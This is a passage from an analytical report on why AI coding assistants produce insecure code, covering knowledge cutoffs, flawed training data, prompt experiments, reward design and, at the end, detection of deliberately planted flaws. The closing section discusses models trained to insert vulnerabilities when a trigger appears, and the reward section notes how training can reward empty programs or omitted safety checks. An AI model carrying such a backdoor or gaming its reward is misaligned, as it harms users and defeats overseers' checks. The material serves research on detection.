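| Vulnerability became public | First safe release | Vulnerable without lookup | Vulnerable with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | After the cutoff | 30 | 4 |
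| Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | 20 | 3 |
| Before the cutoff | Before the cutoff | 100 | 13 |
| Total | | 150 | 20 |

The lookup removes 130 of the 150 vulnerable versions, or 87%. The knowledge cutoff can explain at most 50 of the 150, or 33%, because in the other 100 cases both the warning and the safe release were public before the cutoff. The lookup also corrects a model that had the information in its training data and still repeated the more popular version, so separating the two causes requires comparing the dates of the warning and the safe release with the cutoff.

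Running the test with the registry alone is also useful. If the rate falls only after the tester adds the vulnerability database, the model needed to know which versions were unsafe, not just which ones existed.

On this evidence, the knowledge cutoff is a minor cause of vulnerable versions. Assistants' tendency to name whichever version was popular for years matters more. A later cutoff would help mainly with recent events such as the attack on the color package, and it would not cover attacks after the new cutoff.

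### Flaws that predate every model

Comparing dates in the same way shows that the knowledge cutoff explains almost none of the weaknesses in the code itself. Researchers publicly described SQL injection in 1998 and showed in 2004 how to break MD5, long before the cutoff of any coding assistant. Yet models still produced SQL injection and outdated cryptography in Veracode's October 2026 tests. Checking a package registry would not prevent these flaws either. For example, a query that joins a user's text into a command is unsafe with any version of the database library.

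The cutoff can matter for security advice that changes over time, such as the recommended number of rounds for hashing a password. That number rises as computers get faster, so a model may suggest one that was adequate when its training data was written but is now too low. The tester can treat the date of the new recommendation like the disclosure date of a vulnerability.

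## Testing how much the training data explains

The usual explanation for weaknesses such as SQL injection is that models learned them from public code. When GitHub launched Copilot, it warned about bugs and outdated functions as well as insecure patterns, according to Dark Reading's *GitHub Unveils AI Tool to Speed Development, but Beware Insecure Code*. GitHub's Copilot page still had almost the same warning at the end of 2022.

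One of Veracode's technology chiefs gives a fuller version of this explanation in TechRadar's *Why LLMs are plateauing*. He points out that public code even includes deliberately insecure programs, such as WebGoat, a Java application for teaching security. Models learn all of this code as normal ways to do a job. He adds that the data changes little over time, which would explain why security changed little between model generations.

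The evidence is much better for some parts of this claim than for others. Audits can find flawed code in the training data, but measuring its effect on a model requires retraining the model on different data.

### Flaws in the training collections

Most companies keep their training data private, so researchers have mainly audited The Stack, a public collection of code that the open research project BigCode assembled for training models. BigCode warns in *The Stack* (2022) that it did not fully scan the collection for malware.

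Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, searched the second version of the collection for files with flaws already fixed elsewhere. They used an archive of the version history of nearly all public projects. Every file has a fingerprint calculated from its contents, so they could find later versions of the same file in any project and read the programmer's message about the change. If the message named a CVE, they counted the older file as vulnerable.

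The most heavily filtered edition has 87 million files. About 10% of them had a newer version, and 14% of those updates were bug fixes, judging by words such as "fix" and "bug" in the commit messages. Newer versions of 19,944 files fixed a known vulnerability, and these fixes referenced 6,947 different CVEs. The typical update dated from 2020, four years before BigCode assembled the collection, so the newer code was already available.

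That is only one file in about 4,400, but the method misses most flaws. Few weaknesses in public code get a CVE number, and a programmer who fixes one may not mention it.

Scanners find many more problems. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (*Quality In, Quality Out*, 2025) ran Semgrep with 686 rules on 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack. It flagged 4.98% of them, mostly for poor practice such as opening a file without specifying its text encoding. A fifth of the flagged functions, about 1% of the total, had a security problem. The most common was unsafe loading of data from untrusted sources, and SQL injection was also in the top five. Xia and Alalfi (*Taught by the Flawed*, 2025) ran the scanner Bandit on 113,811 Python functions from another collection, and it flagged 6.1%. An older study that Improta and colleagues cite reported rates of 39% to 97%, largely because its scanner flagged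 bad indentation and long lines.

The amount of flawed code found in a collection therefore depends on the scanner, just as the measured rate of vulnerable code from an assistant does. An audit can show only that a model could have learned a flaw. Jahanshahi and Mockus acknowledge that they assumed, without testing, that flaws in the data are linked to flaws in the output.

### Differences between languages

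Comparisons between languages at least examine the code that the assistants write. In Veracode's tests, pass rates were far lower for Java than for the other three languages. The explanation in TechRadar is that Java was already popular on servers before programmers widely knew about SQL injection, so public Java code must contain more flaws. But this is an inference from the age of the language, without any measurement of the public code.

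SQL injection also can't account for all of the gap between Java and the other languages. In October 2026 the pass rate on SQL injection tasks was 84% across the four languages. If every failure had been in Java, 64% of the Java SQL tasks would have failed. Those are a quarter of all Java tasks, so they would explain at most 16 points of the 29-point gap between Java and the average of the other languages. Careless old code could explain the remaining failures, but so could unsafe defaults in Java's libraries or the design of the tasks. A better test would compare the share of flawed code in each language's training data with how often the model writes vulnerable code in that language.

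### Models that reproduce known bugs

The link to the training data looks more direct when a model writes exactly the same mistake that a person once published. Asare and colleagues tested this with vulnerabilities and found that Copilot repeated the original flaw somewhat more often than it wrote the fix. Two larger studies looked at ordinary bugs.

Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, started with 63,923 Java bugs that developers had fixed by changing a single statement. They removed duplicates and cases where the fix also changed something else, since the surrounding code could then favour one version. This left 16,899 bugs. They gave the models the code before each bug and compared the statement each model wrote next with the known bug and the known fix. Most completions matched neither. Among those that matched one, the models, including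 Codex, wrote the bug up to twice as often as the fix.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, ran a similar test with seven models on 546 bugs from Defects4J, a well-known collection of real Java bugs. They also counted lines that were merely close to the bug or the fix. On average, each model wrote about 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones, and the rest resembled neither version. GPT-4o wrote the exact historical bug 152 times and the exact fix 151 times. Over all seven models, 415 of the 1,043 buggy lines (40%) were identical to the original bug. (The paper states 44%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

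Guo and colleagues take the identical lines as a sign that the models memorised the bugs. That is plausible for GPT-4o, since 83% of its buggy lines were exact copies. But a programmer wrote the original line because it looked right, and a model that predicts likely code could produce the same line without having seen it. Testing the models on bugs introduced after their knowledge cutoff would separate the two explanations, because a model that repeats new bugs as often as old ones isn't recalling them.

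Like the study by Asare and colleagues, both studies looked only at places where a person had made a mistake, which are hard to get right. GPT-4 wrote the exact correct line in 12% of these cases and in 30% of comparable cases from ordinary code. The bug may also be more common than its fix in public code, since the fixes in the larger collection took about 240 days and any copy made in the meantime keeps the bug. Both studies show that models repeat human mistakes, but they cover functional bugs and don't show how often a model would make the same mistakes if its training data didn't contain them.

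### Retraining a model on filtered code

Improta and colleagues tested that by fine-tuning two copies of DeepSeek-Coder, a small open model already trained on 2 trillion tokens (fragments of text), most of them code. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set. One copy got 4.4 million Python functions, each with a description. The other got the same set without the 257,000 functions that Semgrep had flagged or could not parse. Both models then wrote 551,641 functions from new descriptions, and Semgrep scanned the results.

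| | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on all functions | Fine-tuned on filtered functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with syntax errors | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| Functions flagged for any problem | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Security findings | about 5,150 | about 5,030 | about 2,760 |
| Solved from a set of 164 programming problems | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Filtering reduced the share of flagged functions by 63%. The paper doesn't give the number of security findings, but its totals and percentages imply that the number fell by about 45%.

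A typical example is a function that hashes the ID number of a vehicle listing. The model trained on everything used MD5, and the filtered one used SHA-256:

```
# Fine-tuned on all functions
hashlib.md5(str(listing_id).encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()

# Fine-tuned on filtered functions
hashlib.sha256(str(listing_id).encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()
```

Semgrep flags the first version as broken cryptography. The change is a better habit, but a listing number is hardly a secret, so some of the 45% reduction is in flagged patterns that nobody could exploit.

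Syntax errors appeared in only 0.8% of the training functions but in 7.1% of the model's output. Filtering the bad examples out of the training data lowered the model's rate by less than half a percentage point. The model also often left out the parentheses that call a function, a mistake that was rare in the human code. Some errors therefore come from the model's limited skill and would appear even with perfect data.

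The remaining security findings are harder to interpret. The filtered set contained no function that Semgrep had flagged, yet the model trained on it still produced about 2,760 security findings. These could come from the original 2 trillion tokens, or they could be the model's own mistakes.

### What such an experiment has to hold fixed

A retraining experiment is convincing only if the two models differ only in the flawed code they saw. Improta and colleagues used the same starting model and settings for both, but the amount of training data differed slightly. The filtered set was 5.8% smaller. They also kept the version of each model that made the fewest errors on held-out code, which for the unfiltered model was the one saved after 80% of the data. The filtered model had therefore seen about 4.2 million functions and the unfiltered one about 3.5 million. Errors had levelled off by then,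 so the effect is probably small. A third model, trained after removing 257,000 random functions, would have shown how much the amount of data matters.

*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers, describes a study with a stricter design that tested another kind of defect, code that doesn't compile. The study removed only that code from the training data and kept the architecture, settings, other data and total number of tokens the same. The resulting model wrote correct code more often.

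Functional skill has to stay the same as well, and the two fine-tuned models solved almost the same share of the programming problems.

The models in Xia and Alalfi's smaller experiment were too weak for it to show much. They fine-tuned two copies of CodeT5, an older model, one on all 113,811 functions and one on the 106,846 that Bandit had passed. On three of the five test prompts, neither model wrote usable code. When asked to run a shell command, for example, both produced long runs of nearly identical `if` statements and never ran anything. On a fourth prompt, both wrote secure code. Only the SQL prompt gave different results: the unfiltered model built its query by joining strings, while the filtered model wrote a parameterised query, though a garbled one. Repeating each prompt three times added no information because the answers were identical. Xia and Alalfi call the evidence weak,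 and one differing answer could easily be chance.

Deleting flawed functions from the training data can also remove most examples of a task. If a scanner flags most code that runs system commands, the model is trained on few examples of that task and may avoid it. The scanner would then flag less of the model's code, but the model wouldn't have learned to do the task safely. Replacing each flawed function with its corrected version avoids this. Jahanshahi and Mockus suggest making these replacements across whole collections of training code, since their method already finds the newer version of each file.

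Finally, the tool that grades the output should be independent of the one that filters the training data. In the DeepSeek-Coder experiment, Semgrep did both. Flaws it can't recognise stayed in both training sets and went uncounted in both outputs, so the 45% applies only to flaws that Semgrep detects. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) describes a test that separated the two steps more. A model judge selected vulnerability-free code for fine-tuning, and the researchers measured the result partly with an outside set of security tests. Security improved, and the models wrote working code at least as often as before. Fine-tuning on code that nobody had reviewed for security improved the models' programming ability but could make their code less secure.

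### Adding secure or insecure examples

Other experiments add examples instead of removing them. Livshits describes one that used prefix tuning on the model CodeGen-2.7B. Prefix tuning leaves the model's own parameters unchanged and trains a short set of numbers that steers it. The training examples were security fixes, each showing the code before and after. The share of secure programs rose from 59% to 92%, although he notes that the technique may make the code work less often. He and colleagues also cite what appears to be the same work as finding that a small set of manually checked security fixes led to safer code that worked better than an unchecked set about 19 times as large.

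According to Improta and colleagues, Cotroneo and colleagues fine-tuned models on fewer than 700 functions with varying shares of vulnerable code, and the rate of vulnerable output rose faster than the share of vulnerable examples. The experiment simulated an attack on the training data, but the result also bears on ordinary training, because an effect that grows with its suspected cause is unlikely to be a coincidence.

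These experiments show that changing a model's training examples can change how often it writes insecure code, but not that bad examples caused the original rate. A model might write unsafe code for some other reason and still improve after training on security fixes.

### Why imitation predicts a mixture

Training data that contains insecure code also contains a great deal of secure code. A model that imitates this data should write both kinds, roughly in proportion. The DeepSeek-Coder experiment fits this fairly well. Semgrep flagged 5.0% of the training functions and 5.9% of what the model wrote after training on them. About 1% of the training functions had a security problem, and the output had about 0.9 security findings per 100 functions.

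The proportion also depends on how the assistant picks each fragment. Developers can set a "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the choice. Suppose that a decision comes down to two options, an unsafe one to which the model gives probability p and a safe one with probability 1 − p. At temperature T,

share of unsafe answers = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At T = 1 this is p. If p is 60%, the share of unsafe answers is 69% at T = 0.5 and 88% at T = 0.2. If p is 30%, the share falls to 16% and 1% at the same temperatures. A low temperature favors whichever version is more common, so a modest majority of safe or unsafe code in the training data can become a near-total majority in the assistant's answers to that task. This may partly explain why Copilot's flaw rate in 2021 ranged from 19% for one weakness to 88% for another.

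So WebGoat's presence in the data explains little by itself. One teaching application matters only if it shifts the balance between secure and insecure examples for a particular job, and in most jobs ordinary projects must far outnumber it. The prefix tuning result suggests that the model had learned the secure versions too, because the tuning raised the secure share to 92% without changing the model's parameters. In the study by Jesse and colleagues, Codex gave the known bugs and the known fixes about equal probability, and adding an automatically written comment before the statement shifted most models towards the fix.

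Models that probably share much of their training data can also differ a lot, as the four versions of GPT-5 did in Veracode's test. According to TechRadar, the versions that work through a problem before answering did much better. If public code hardly changes from year to year, the recent gains in Anthropic's models must also come from something else, such as the examples developers choose for the later stages of training.

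### How much of the rate the data accounts for

The best single figure is the 45% fall in security findings after filtering, but it comes from one small model, one language and one scanner. It also covers a wide range of Python functions, few of which have anything to do with security, so nobody can use it to work out how much of the roughly 40% flaw rate in tests with tasks that invite a flaw comes from the training data.

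The 45% estimate could also be biased in either direction. The fine-tuning data contained at most 4.5 billion tokens, about 0.2% as many as the model's earlier training data. Cleaning that earlier data too might remove many of the remaining findings, which would make 45% an underestimate for this model. It could be an overestimate for real vulnerabilities, because Semgrep misses some and flags some harmless code.

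On this evidence, training data is a cause of insecure code and probably a large one. Models learn the unsafe versions from it, and changing it changed the rate of vulnerable code in every experiment large enough to measure a change. But it doesn't determine which version a model writes for a given request, and none of these experiments used a current commercial assistant.

Outsiders can't easily run this kind of test on a commercial assistant, because they have neither the data nor the means to retrain it. He and colleagues found few studies that isolate one property of a training set, and they note that an output can't be traced reliably to the code behind it when the sources are undisclosed. Open models are a partial substitute. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) uses StarCoder2 because its training collection, the second version of The Stack, is public. With such a model,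 a researcher can count the joined and parameterised queries in the data and compare their proportions with those in the model's output. But the result may not carry over to a commercial assistant, because its later training may be very different.

For a closed model, an outsider can't find out how much flawed code it was trained on, whether the developer filtered any of it, or how many secure examples the developer added afterwards. TechRadar can only guess that OpenAI added secure examples for GPT-5. An outsider also can't rule out that a developer added insecure ones. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) presents a way to train models to write safer code and warns that someone could misuse it to make them write unsafe code.

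A developer could settle much of this question without publishing its data. It could train two small models from scratch, one on its usual code and one on the same code with the flawed functions corrected, then report how often each model writes vulnerable code and how each scores on functional tests.

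## Testing how much instructions, context and training goals explain

A model may have learned both the string-joined and the parameterised query and still write the string-joined one. One explanation is that neither the prompt nor the later stages of training favour the safe version, because the prompt doesn't mention security and the training rewards code that works. This is consistent with the evidence on flawed public code, since a model can learn an unsafe habit from its training data even if it has also learned the safe alternative.

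Outsiders can test much of this even on a closed assistant, because they control the prompt. They change one thing, rerun the same tasks, and attribute any difference in the vulnerable rate to that change. The model, the number of attempts, the temperature and the judge have to stay the same. Testers also have to count the answers that contain no usable code, because a prompt that changes how often the model refuses also changes which programs reach the judge.

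### One SQL task in 17 versions

Pearce and colleagues did this in 2021 with the 17 versions of a single SQL task. The task was to complete a function that removes a visitor's email address from all mailing lists. One version served as the control, and each of the others changed one feature of it. These are the results for nine of the versions:

| Change to the control prompt | Vulnerable programs |
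|---|---|
| None (control) | 6 of 25 |
| Names a well-known Python developer as the author | 4 of 25 |
| Names the study's lead author as the author | 11 of 24 |
| Misspells words in comments and function names | 13 of 23 |
| Adds "in a secure manner" to the comment | 10 of 25 |
| Adds a comment that an SQL injection flaw has been fixed | 12 of 25 |
| Removes the comment that describes the function | 13 of 25 |
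| Adds a safe database function above the gap | 0 of 18 |
| Adds a vulnerable database function above the gap | 17 of 18 |

Chance could account for most of the differences between rows. Excluding the two versions that add a database function, 135 of 371 programs (36%) were vulnerable. If the other 15 versions all had a true rate of 36%, their counts would usually fall between about 4 and 14 out of 25, and the actual counts run from 4 to 13. So the experiment doesn't show that asking for security made Copilot's code worse, although the count rose from 6 to 10. It also gives no sign that asking helped.

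The results for the two added functions are very unlikely to be due to chance. If the true rate were 36%, 18 safe programs in a row would occur about three times in 10,000, and 17 vulnerable ones out of 18 would be rarer still. Copilot and its training data were the same in every version, so the difference between 0% and 94% must come from the code above the gap. Pearce and colleagues suggest that existing SQL code in a project is the strongest predictor of whether Copilot adds more vulnerable SQL. This fits a model that continues a file in the style it began with.

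This result comes from one task and one early model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others. But it means a test that starts every prompt from an empty file can overestimate or underestimate how often an assistant writes insecure code in a real project.

### Three reminders in BaxBench

*BaxBench*, which uses exploits to test complete server applications, ran a larger test of instructions. It gave several of the strongest models three versions of each prompt. The first didn't mention security. The second added a generic reminder to follow best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. The third also listed and described the weaknesses that the scenario could lead to. *BaxBench* calls this last prompt unrealistic, because a developer would have to foresee every weakness, and uses it to estimate the most that prompting could achieve.

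With the detailed reminder, every model had its highest share of programs that were both correct and secure, but generally fewer programs worked. In some scenarios, such as a logging service and a message board, reminders changed the answers from mostly insecure to almost all secure. The logging service scenario tests for log injection, a flaw that models nearly always left in their code when Veracode's tasks didn't mention security.

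One scenario asks for a calculator that takes an expression such as `1 + 2*3`. The model Qwen2.5 72B wrote very different code with and without security instructions (the second version is simplified here):

```
# Without security instructions: runs any code the user sends
result = str(eval(request.expression))

# With security instructions: accepts only the listed operations
operations = {ast.Add: operator.add, ast.Sub: operator.sub,
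              ast.Mult: operator.mul, ast.Div: operator.truediv}
tree = ast.parse(request.expression, mode="eval")
result = calculate(tree, operations)
```

The model could evidently write the safe version, but the unsafe one is a single line and passes every functional test. Among working programs, secure ones were 5.9% longer on average than insecure ones across all scenarios, and 15.1% longer for the calculator.

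In figures that Farinha cites, the detailed reminder raised Claude Opus 4.5's correct-and-secure rate from 56.1% to 68.6%. With that reminder, 81% of its programs worked, so about 15% of the working ones were still open to an attack that the prompt had warned about. It is unclear how much the reminder reduces the number of working programs. In Farinha's own runs, with 28 scenarios each, that number rose from 26 to 27 in one setup and fell from 24 to 18 in another.

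### Naming the risks before writing the code

A realistic prompt can't include the test's list of weaknesses, but a model can try to predict it. Xu and colleagues built a tool called BRACE that does this in three steps:

1. A language model reads the task and lists the weaknesses that could plausibly arise. It sees neither the expected weakness nor any code.
2. The tool discards any entry that isn't in the CWE list and attaches MITRE's description and advice to the rest.
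3. The coding model receives the original task with this text added, and writes the program.

The test used CyberNative, a public collection of coding questions that tend to produce vulnerable code. The table shows the share of programs that a model judge rated safe.

| Added to the task | Six commercial models | Four smaller open models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | – |
| A general request for secure code | 84.3% | 33.9% |
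| Weaknesses drawn at random, with descriptions and advice | – | 44.2% |
| Names and numbers of the predicted weaknesses only | – | 88.0% |
| Predicted weaknesses, with descriptions and advice | 95.4% | 91.2% |

The commercial models, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote far more secure code when simply asked to. The small open models did not improve nearly as much until the prompt named the right weakness. A name such as "SQL injection" doesn't explain how to prevent the flaw, so the models must have supplied the defence themselves. Naming random weaknesses added just as much security text but helped far less, so mentioning security was not enough by itself. The share of safe code peaked when the prompt listed three to five weaknesses, and with 100 it fell below 40% on the C++ tasks.

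Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the small models with four published methods for making code safer, three of which used other examples from CyberNative. The best method averaged 67.8%, so a well-chosen hint helped these models more than extra training on secure examples.

The large gains on CyberNative partly reflect its questions and its judge. Some questions explicitly ask for something unsafe, such as copying a long text into a space that is too small with a function that doesn't check the length. A model that follows these instructions fails, so the 21.8% reflects obedience as well as carelessness. The judge is a small model that Xu and colleagues trained on CyberNative. It correctly judged 95.5% of CyberNative's own programs but only 83.8% of 142 newly generated ones that people had labelled. Errors of that size could explain much of the gap between 84.3% and 95.4%, but hardly the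 jump from 21.8%.

Tests that run the code show smaller gains. On CWEval, a set of 119 tasks with functional and security tests, six open models got ten attempts at each task. They produced at least one program that was both correct and secure for 49.7% of tasks without any security text, 61.9% with a general request and 69.6% with BRACE. On 308 BaxBench tasks, Xu and colleagues tested only Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google:

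| Added to the task | Working | Correct and secure | Working programs with a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.9% | 33.8% | 49% |
| A general request for secure code | 64.6% | 37.3% | 42% |
| BRACE | 62.0% | 42.2% | 32% |

So BRACE removed about a third of the successful attacks on working programs, and about 12 of the 308 programs stopped working.

BRACE also can predict only risks that follow from the task description. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss a weakness that arises from a choice the model makes while writing the code.

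### Supplying the security requirements

Farinha approached the same question from ordinary engineering practice. In a well-run project, someone decides what security properties the software needs before anyone writes it. Most evaluations instead give the model a functional task and then attack the result with hidden security tests. A failure can therefore mean that the model couldn't build a defence, or that it didn't infer that the user wanted one.

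He took security requirements from a manual he had written and had a tool select the ones that applied to each task. The coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, wrote 59 short Python programs once without the requirements and once with them. The number of programs that passed every security test rose from 26 to 46. 23 tasks went from failing to passing and 3 went from passing to failing, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. The agent passed none of the nine log injection tests without the requirements and all nine with them. On cross-site scripting, it passed 14 of 19 tests without them and all 19 with them.

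The requirements were often just short labels. For a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers, one label called for "controlled failure" and error messages that reveal nothing. The model's code rejected any input above 100,000, a limit that wasn't in the requirement. The version it wrote without the requirements had no upper limit.

The agent also added protections that no test checked for. Of the 28 BaxBench applications that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote with the requirements, 16 had some form of rate or resource limit, compared with none of those written from the ordinary prompt. Missing limits were the most common kind of flaw in Theori's whole applications, so some of those limits may have been missing because nobody asked for them.

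Again, fewer programs worked. The number of Python programs that passed all their functional tests fell from 25 to 20, and the number that were both correct and secure rose only from 12 to 18, a difference that could be due to chance. On BaxBench, working applications fell from 26 to 21 and correct-and-secure ones rose from 17 to 18. Some of the new failures came from tests that use unrealistically short passwords and keys, as described earlier, and others from ordinary coding errors.

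The samples are small, with one attempt per task, and Farinha was testing his own tool. GPT-4o, which is sometimes lenient, scored the Python tasks. The BaxBench attacks are a stricter check, and the share of working applications on which no attack succeeded rose from 65% of 26 to 86% of 21. Those two sets of applications don't cover all the same scenarios.

### Evidence that prompts only move the flaws

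Other researchers found that security prompts did little or changed only the kind of flaw. Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, gave 424 Python tasks from CyberNative to GPT-4o and the small open model Llama 3.1-8B, using five prompts. The first only told the models to write a complete solution. The second added rules about format and quality, and the other three asked for secure code in different ways, for instance by citing MITRE's Top 25 or by warning that hostile users might reach the program. The researchers checked the resulting code with Bandit and CodeQL.

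The security prompts didn't consistently lower the overall share of flagged code. For GPT-4o, high-severity findings fell from 20.8% to 13.6% as the prompts got stronger, while low-severity findings rose from 32% to 43.5%. Llama's results shifted less and in no clear direction.

Some of this may be a real improvement that the scanners record only as a change in the mix of findings. Bandit gives a high severity to a system command that a program builds from text and passes to a command shell, and a low severity to the safer call that bypasses the shell. A program that switches to the safer call still has a finding, but it is much less exposed to attack.

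Refusals complicate the comparison further. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o gave no usable code for 338 of the 424 tasks, compared with only 37 to 52 for the other prompts. Any comparison with the simplest prompt is therefore between 86 programs and about 380, and the 86 probably come from the tasks least likely to trigger a refusal.

CodeQL also barely distinguishes insecure programs from secure ones in this collection. In a check by Xu and colleagues, it flagged 150 of 400 insecure programs and 148 of 400 secure ones. When a task demands an unsafe function and the model substitutes a safe one without saying so, Xu and colleagues count that as a success. Urmi and colleagues instead call it semantic drift and warn that the program may no longer do what the user requested. Functional tests written for the user's purpose could check this, but a scanner can't.

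Flood (2026), in *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, a report from the security consultancy IOActive, tested nine models with six levels of instruction. The levels ran from no mention of security, through the words "Write secure code", to detailed examples and a request that the model review its own output. Scores from automated detectors moved in opposite directions for different models:

| Model | No mention of security | "Write secure code" | Examples of safe and unsafe code | Review of its own output |
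|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.9% | 61.7% | 61.8% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.3% | 59.1% | 59.8% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 54.1% | 51.1% | 59.0% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 51.0% | 56.8% | 53.5% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 60.3% | 53.9% | 56.0% | 53.6% |

The short request lowered the scores of seven of the nine models. Only the two Claude models improved, by 4 to 6 points. These gains are far smaller than the rise from 21.8% to 84.3% on CyberNative, and the detectors may be part of the reason. In the main part of the study, 25 of the 27 models and tools scored between 54% and 63%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6. Small changes between prompts don't mean much when the method barely separates a 2023 model from a 2026 one.

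The tool around the model affected the score more than the wording of the prompt did. GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% when Flood called it directly, 78.7% inside OpenAI's Codex application, and 83.8% in Codex with added security instructions. Testers therefore need to measure an instruction's effect in the tool people use.

### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and training rewards steps that lead to good results. Such a model could list the risks of a task itself, whereas BRACE uses a separate model to do this. In the BaxBench experiment, the three reasoning models (OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) improved considerably with the generic reminder alone. The others showed no significant improvement until the prompt named the weaknesses. The researchers conclude that strong reasoning matters for anticipating complex vulnerabilities.

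Reasoning made no visible difference in Flood's main test, which never mentions security. The reasoning models o1, o3 and o3-mini scored 55.7%, 58.2% and 54.4%, and the older GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored 57.9% and 56.6%. Veracode's results are evidence against one way to reconcile the two results, which is that reasoning helps a model work out what a security request implies but doesn't lead it to think of security unprompted. Veracode's prompts don't mention security either, yet the GPT-5 versions that reason did much better than GPT-5-chat.

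The models in all of these comparisons differ in other ways besides reasoning, such as size, age and training examples. BaxBench also took only one answer per task from the reasoning models, because of the cost, and ten from the others, so the reasoning results are less precise. A cleaner test would run the same tasks on one model with adjustable reasoning, at its lowest and highest settings, with and without a generic reminder. If reasoning mainly helps a model act on a request, the reminder should help more at the highest setting.

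### Why a model might not use what it knows

The prompt experiments show that models can often write the secure version, but not why they write the insecure one when the prompt doesn't mention security. At least three explanations fit the results. The model may be doing what the user asked, as with the unsafe copying function. The unsafe version may be more common in public code, so the model writes it unless something in the prompt favours the secure one. Or training may have rewarded short programs that pass their tests. An instruction to write secure code would help in all three cases, so the improvement doesn't show which explanation is right.

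The contributions of different causes also don't have to add up to 100%. On CyberNative, a general request cut the share of unsafe programs from 78.2% to 15.7%, a reduction of 80%. Filtering flawed functions out of the fine-tuning data cut DeepSeek-Coder's security findings by about 45%. Even if both figures came from the same model and tasks, their total of 125% would not be a contradiction. A flaw may require both an unsafe habit and a prompt that doesn't counter it, in which case removing either one prevents the flaw.

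Some instructions also do little to improve security, which points to other causes. Telling an agent which weakness a SusVibes task involved raised its correct-and-secure rate only slightly, because the agent still had to find where in a large project that weakness could arise. Asking models to avoid vulnerable package versions barely worked either, because a model can't follow that request if it never learned, or can't recall, which releases are vulnerable. If naming a weakness fixes the code, the model already had the knowledge it needed. Otherwise, the tester should check whether the model lacks the skill, the facts or a view of the relevant part of the project.

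### Rewarding security during training

Testing whether training goals cause insecure code requires experiments on training itself. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score comes only from functional tests, a database query built by joining strings earns the same reward as a parameterised one, so training does not favour the safe version. If a safety check makes a test fail, the reward favours leaving the check out. For example, an application that rejects the five-character password in BaxBench's tests would lose points.

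The obvious remedy is to score security too, but the details of the score matter a great deal. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) proposes this reward:

reward = 0.6 × functional score + 0.4 × security score

The functional score depends on the tests the program passes, and the security score falls when Bandit finds something. A program that passes every test but gets the worst security score receives a reward of 0.6. A program with no findings that passes only 40% of its tests receives more, 0.24 + 0.4 = 0.64. An empty program still receives 0.4 because it gives Bandit nothing to flag.

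The pilot for this method can't show whether the security part of the reward works. Bandit found no security problems in any of the programs, so they all received the full 0.4 for security, and their rewards differed only by how well they worked. Measuring the effect of such a reward requires tasks on which the untrained model often writes insecure code.

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) tries to prevent models from earning reward for empty programs. Its method, SecCoderX, scores security with a model trained to detect vulnerabilities. It also compares each new program with the one the coding model wrote before reinforcement learning, and reduces the reward if the length or structure differs greatly. A secure program that is too short to be useful gets a negative score on the part of the reward that links security with function.

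This takes less work than writing functional tests for every task, but similarity to the old program is only a proxy for whether the new one works. Rewarding similarity could also discourage the fixes that need the most change. A parameterised query looks almost the same as one built by joining strings, so it would keep nearly all of its reward. The safe calculator replaces one line with a small parser, so it would lose some reward, even though it does the same job and fixes the more dangerous vulnerability.

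## Testing whether a weakness is deliberate

A developer that can reward a model for secure code can also reward it for flawed code. Researchers have already trained models to write flawed code only when a certain cue appears in the prompt. A saboteur can use the same string-joined query that models write without any sabotage. McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, warns that people could dismiss planted flaws as hallucinations or poorly written code. People can also mistake ordinary bad code for sabotage, especially if an assistant writes a lot of it.

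### How much one flaw proves

Suppose someone has trained an assistant to add a flaw to 5% of the answers that would otherwise be clean. If the baseline rate is b, then

rate with sabotage = b + 0.05 × (1 − b)

A flawed answer is evidence of sabotage only to the extent that sabotage makes flaws more likely. By Bayes' rule, each flawed answer multiplies the odds of sabotage by the flaw rate with sabotage divided by the flaw rate without it. If sabotage raises the flaw rate from 40% to 43%, the factor is about 1.08. If it raises the rate from 1% to 5.95%, the factor is about 6. Starting odds of 1 to 1,000 would become 1.08 to 1,000 after one flawed answer in the first case and 6 to 1,000 in the second. A clean answer multiplies the odds by 0.95 at any baseline flaw rate.

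Many answers together can still give strong evidence. If the sabotage is real and the tester knows the baseline exactly, it takes about 80 answers on average to raise the odds of sabotage a hundredfold when the baseline is 1%, and about 2,500 when it is 40%.

In practice the tester has to measure the baseline too, usually by comparing answers to prompts with and without a suspected trigger. The usual formula for the size of each group is

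answers per group = 7.85 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of vulnerable code. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal and an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real.

| Baseline rate | Rate with sabotage | One flaw multiplies the odds by | Answers per group to detect this sabotage | Answers per group to detect a one-point rise |
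|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.95% | 5.95 | 210 | 2,300 |
| 10% | 14.5% | 1.45 | 830 | 14,700 |
| 20% | 24% | 1.20 | 1,700 | 25,600 |
| 40% | 43% | 1.08 | 4,200 | 37,800 |

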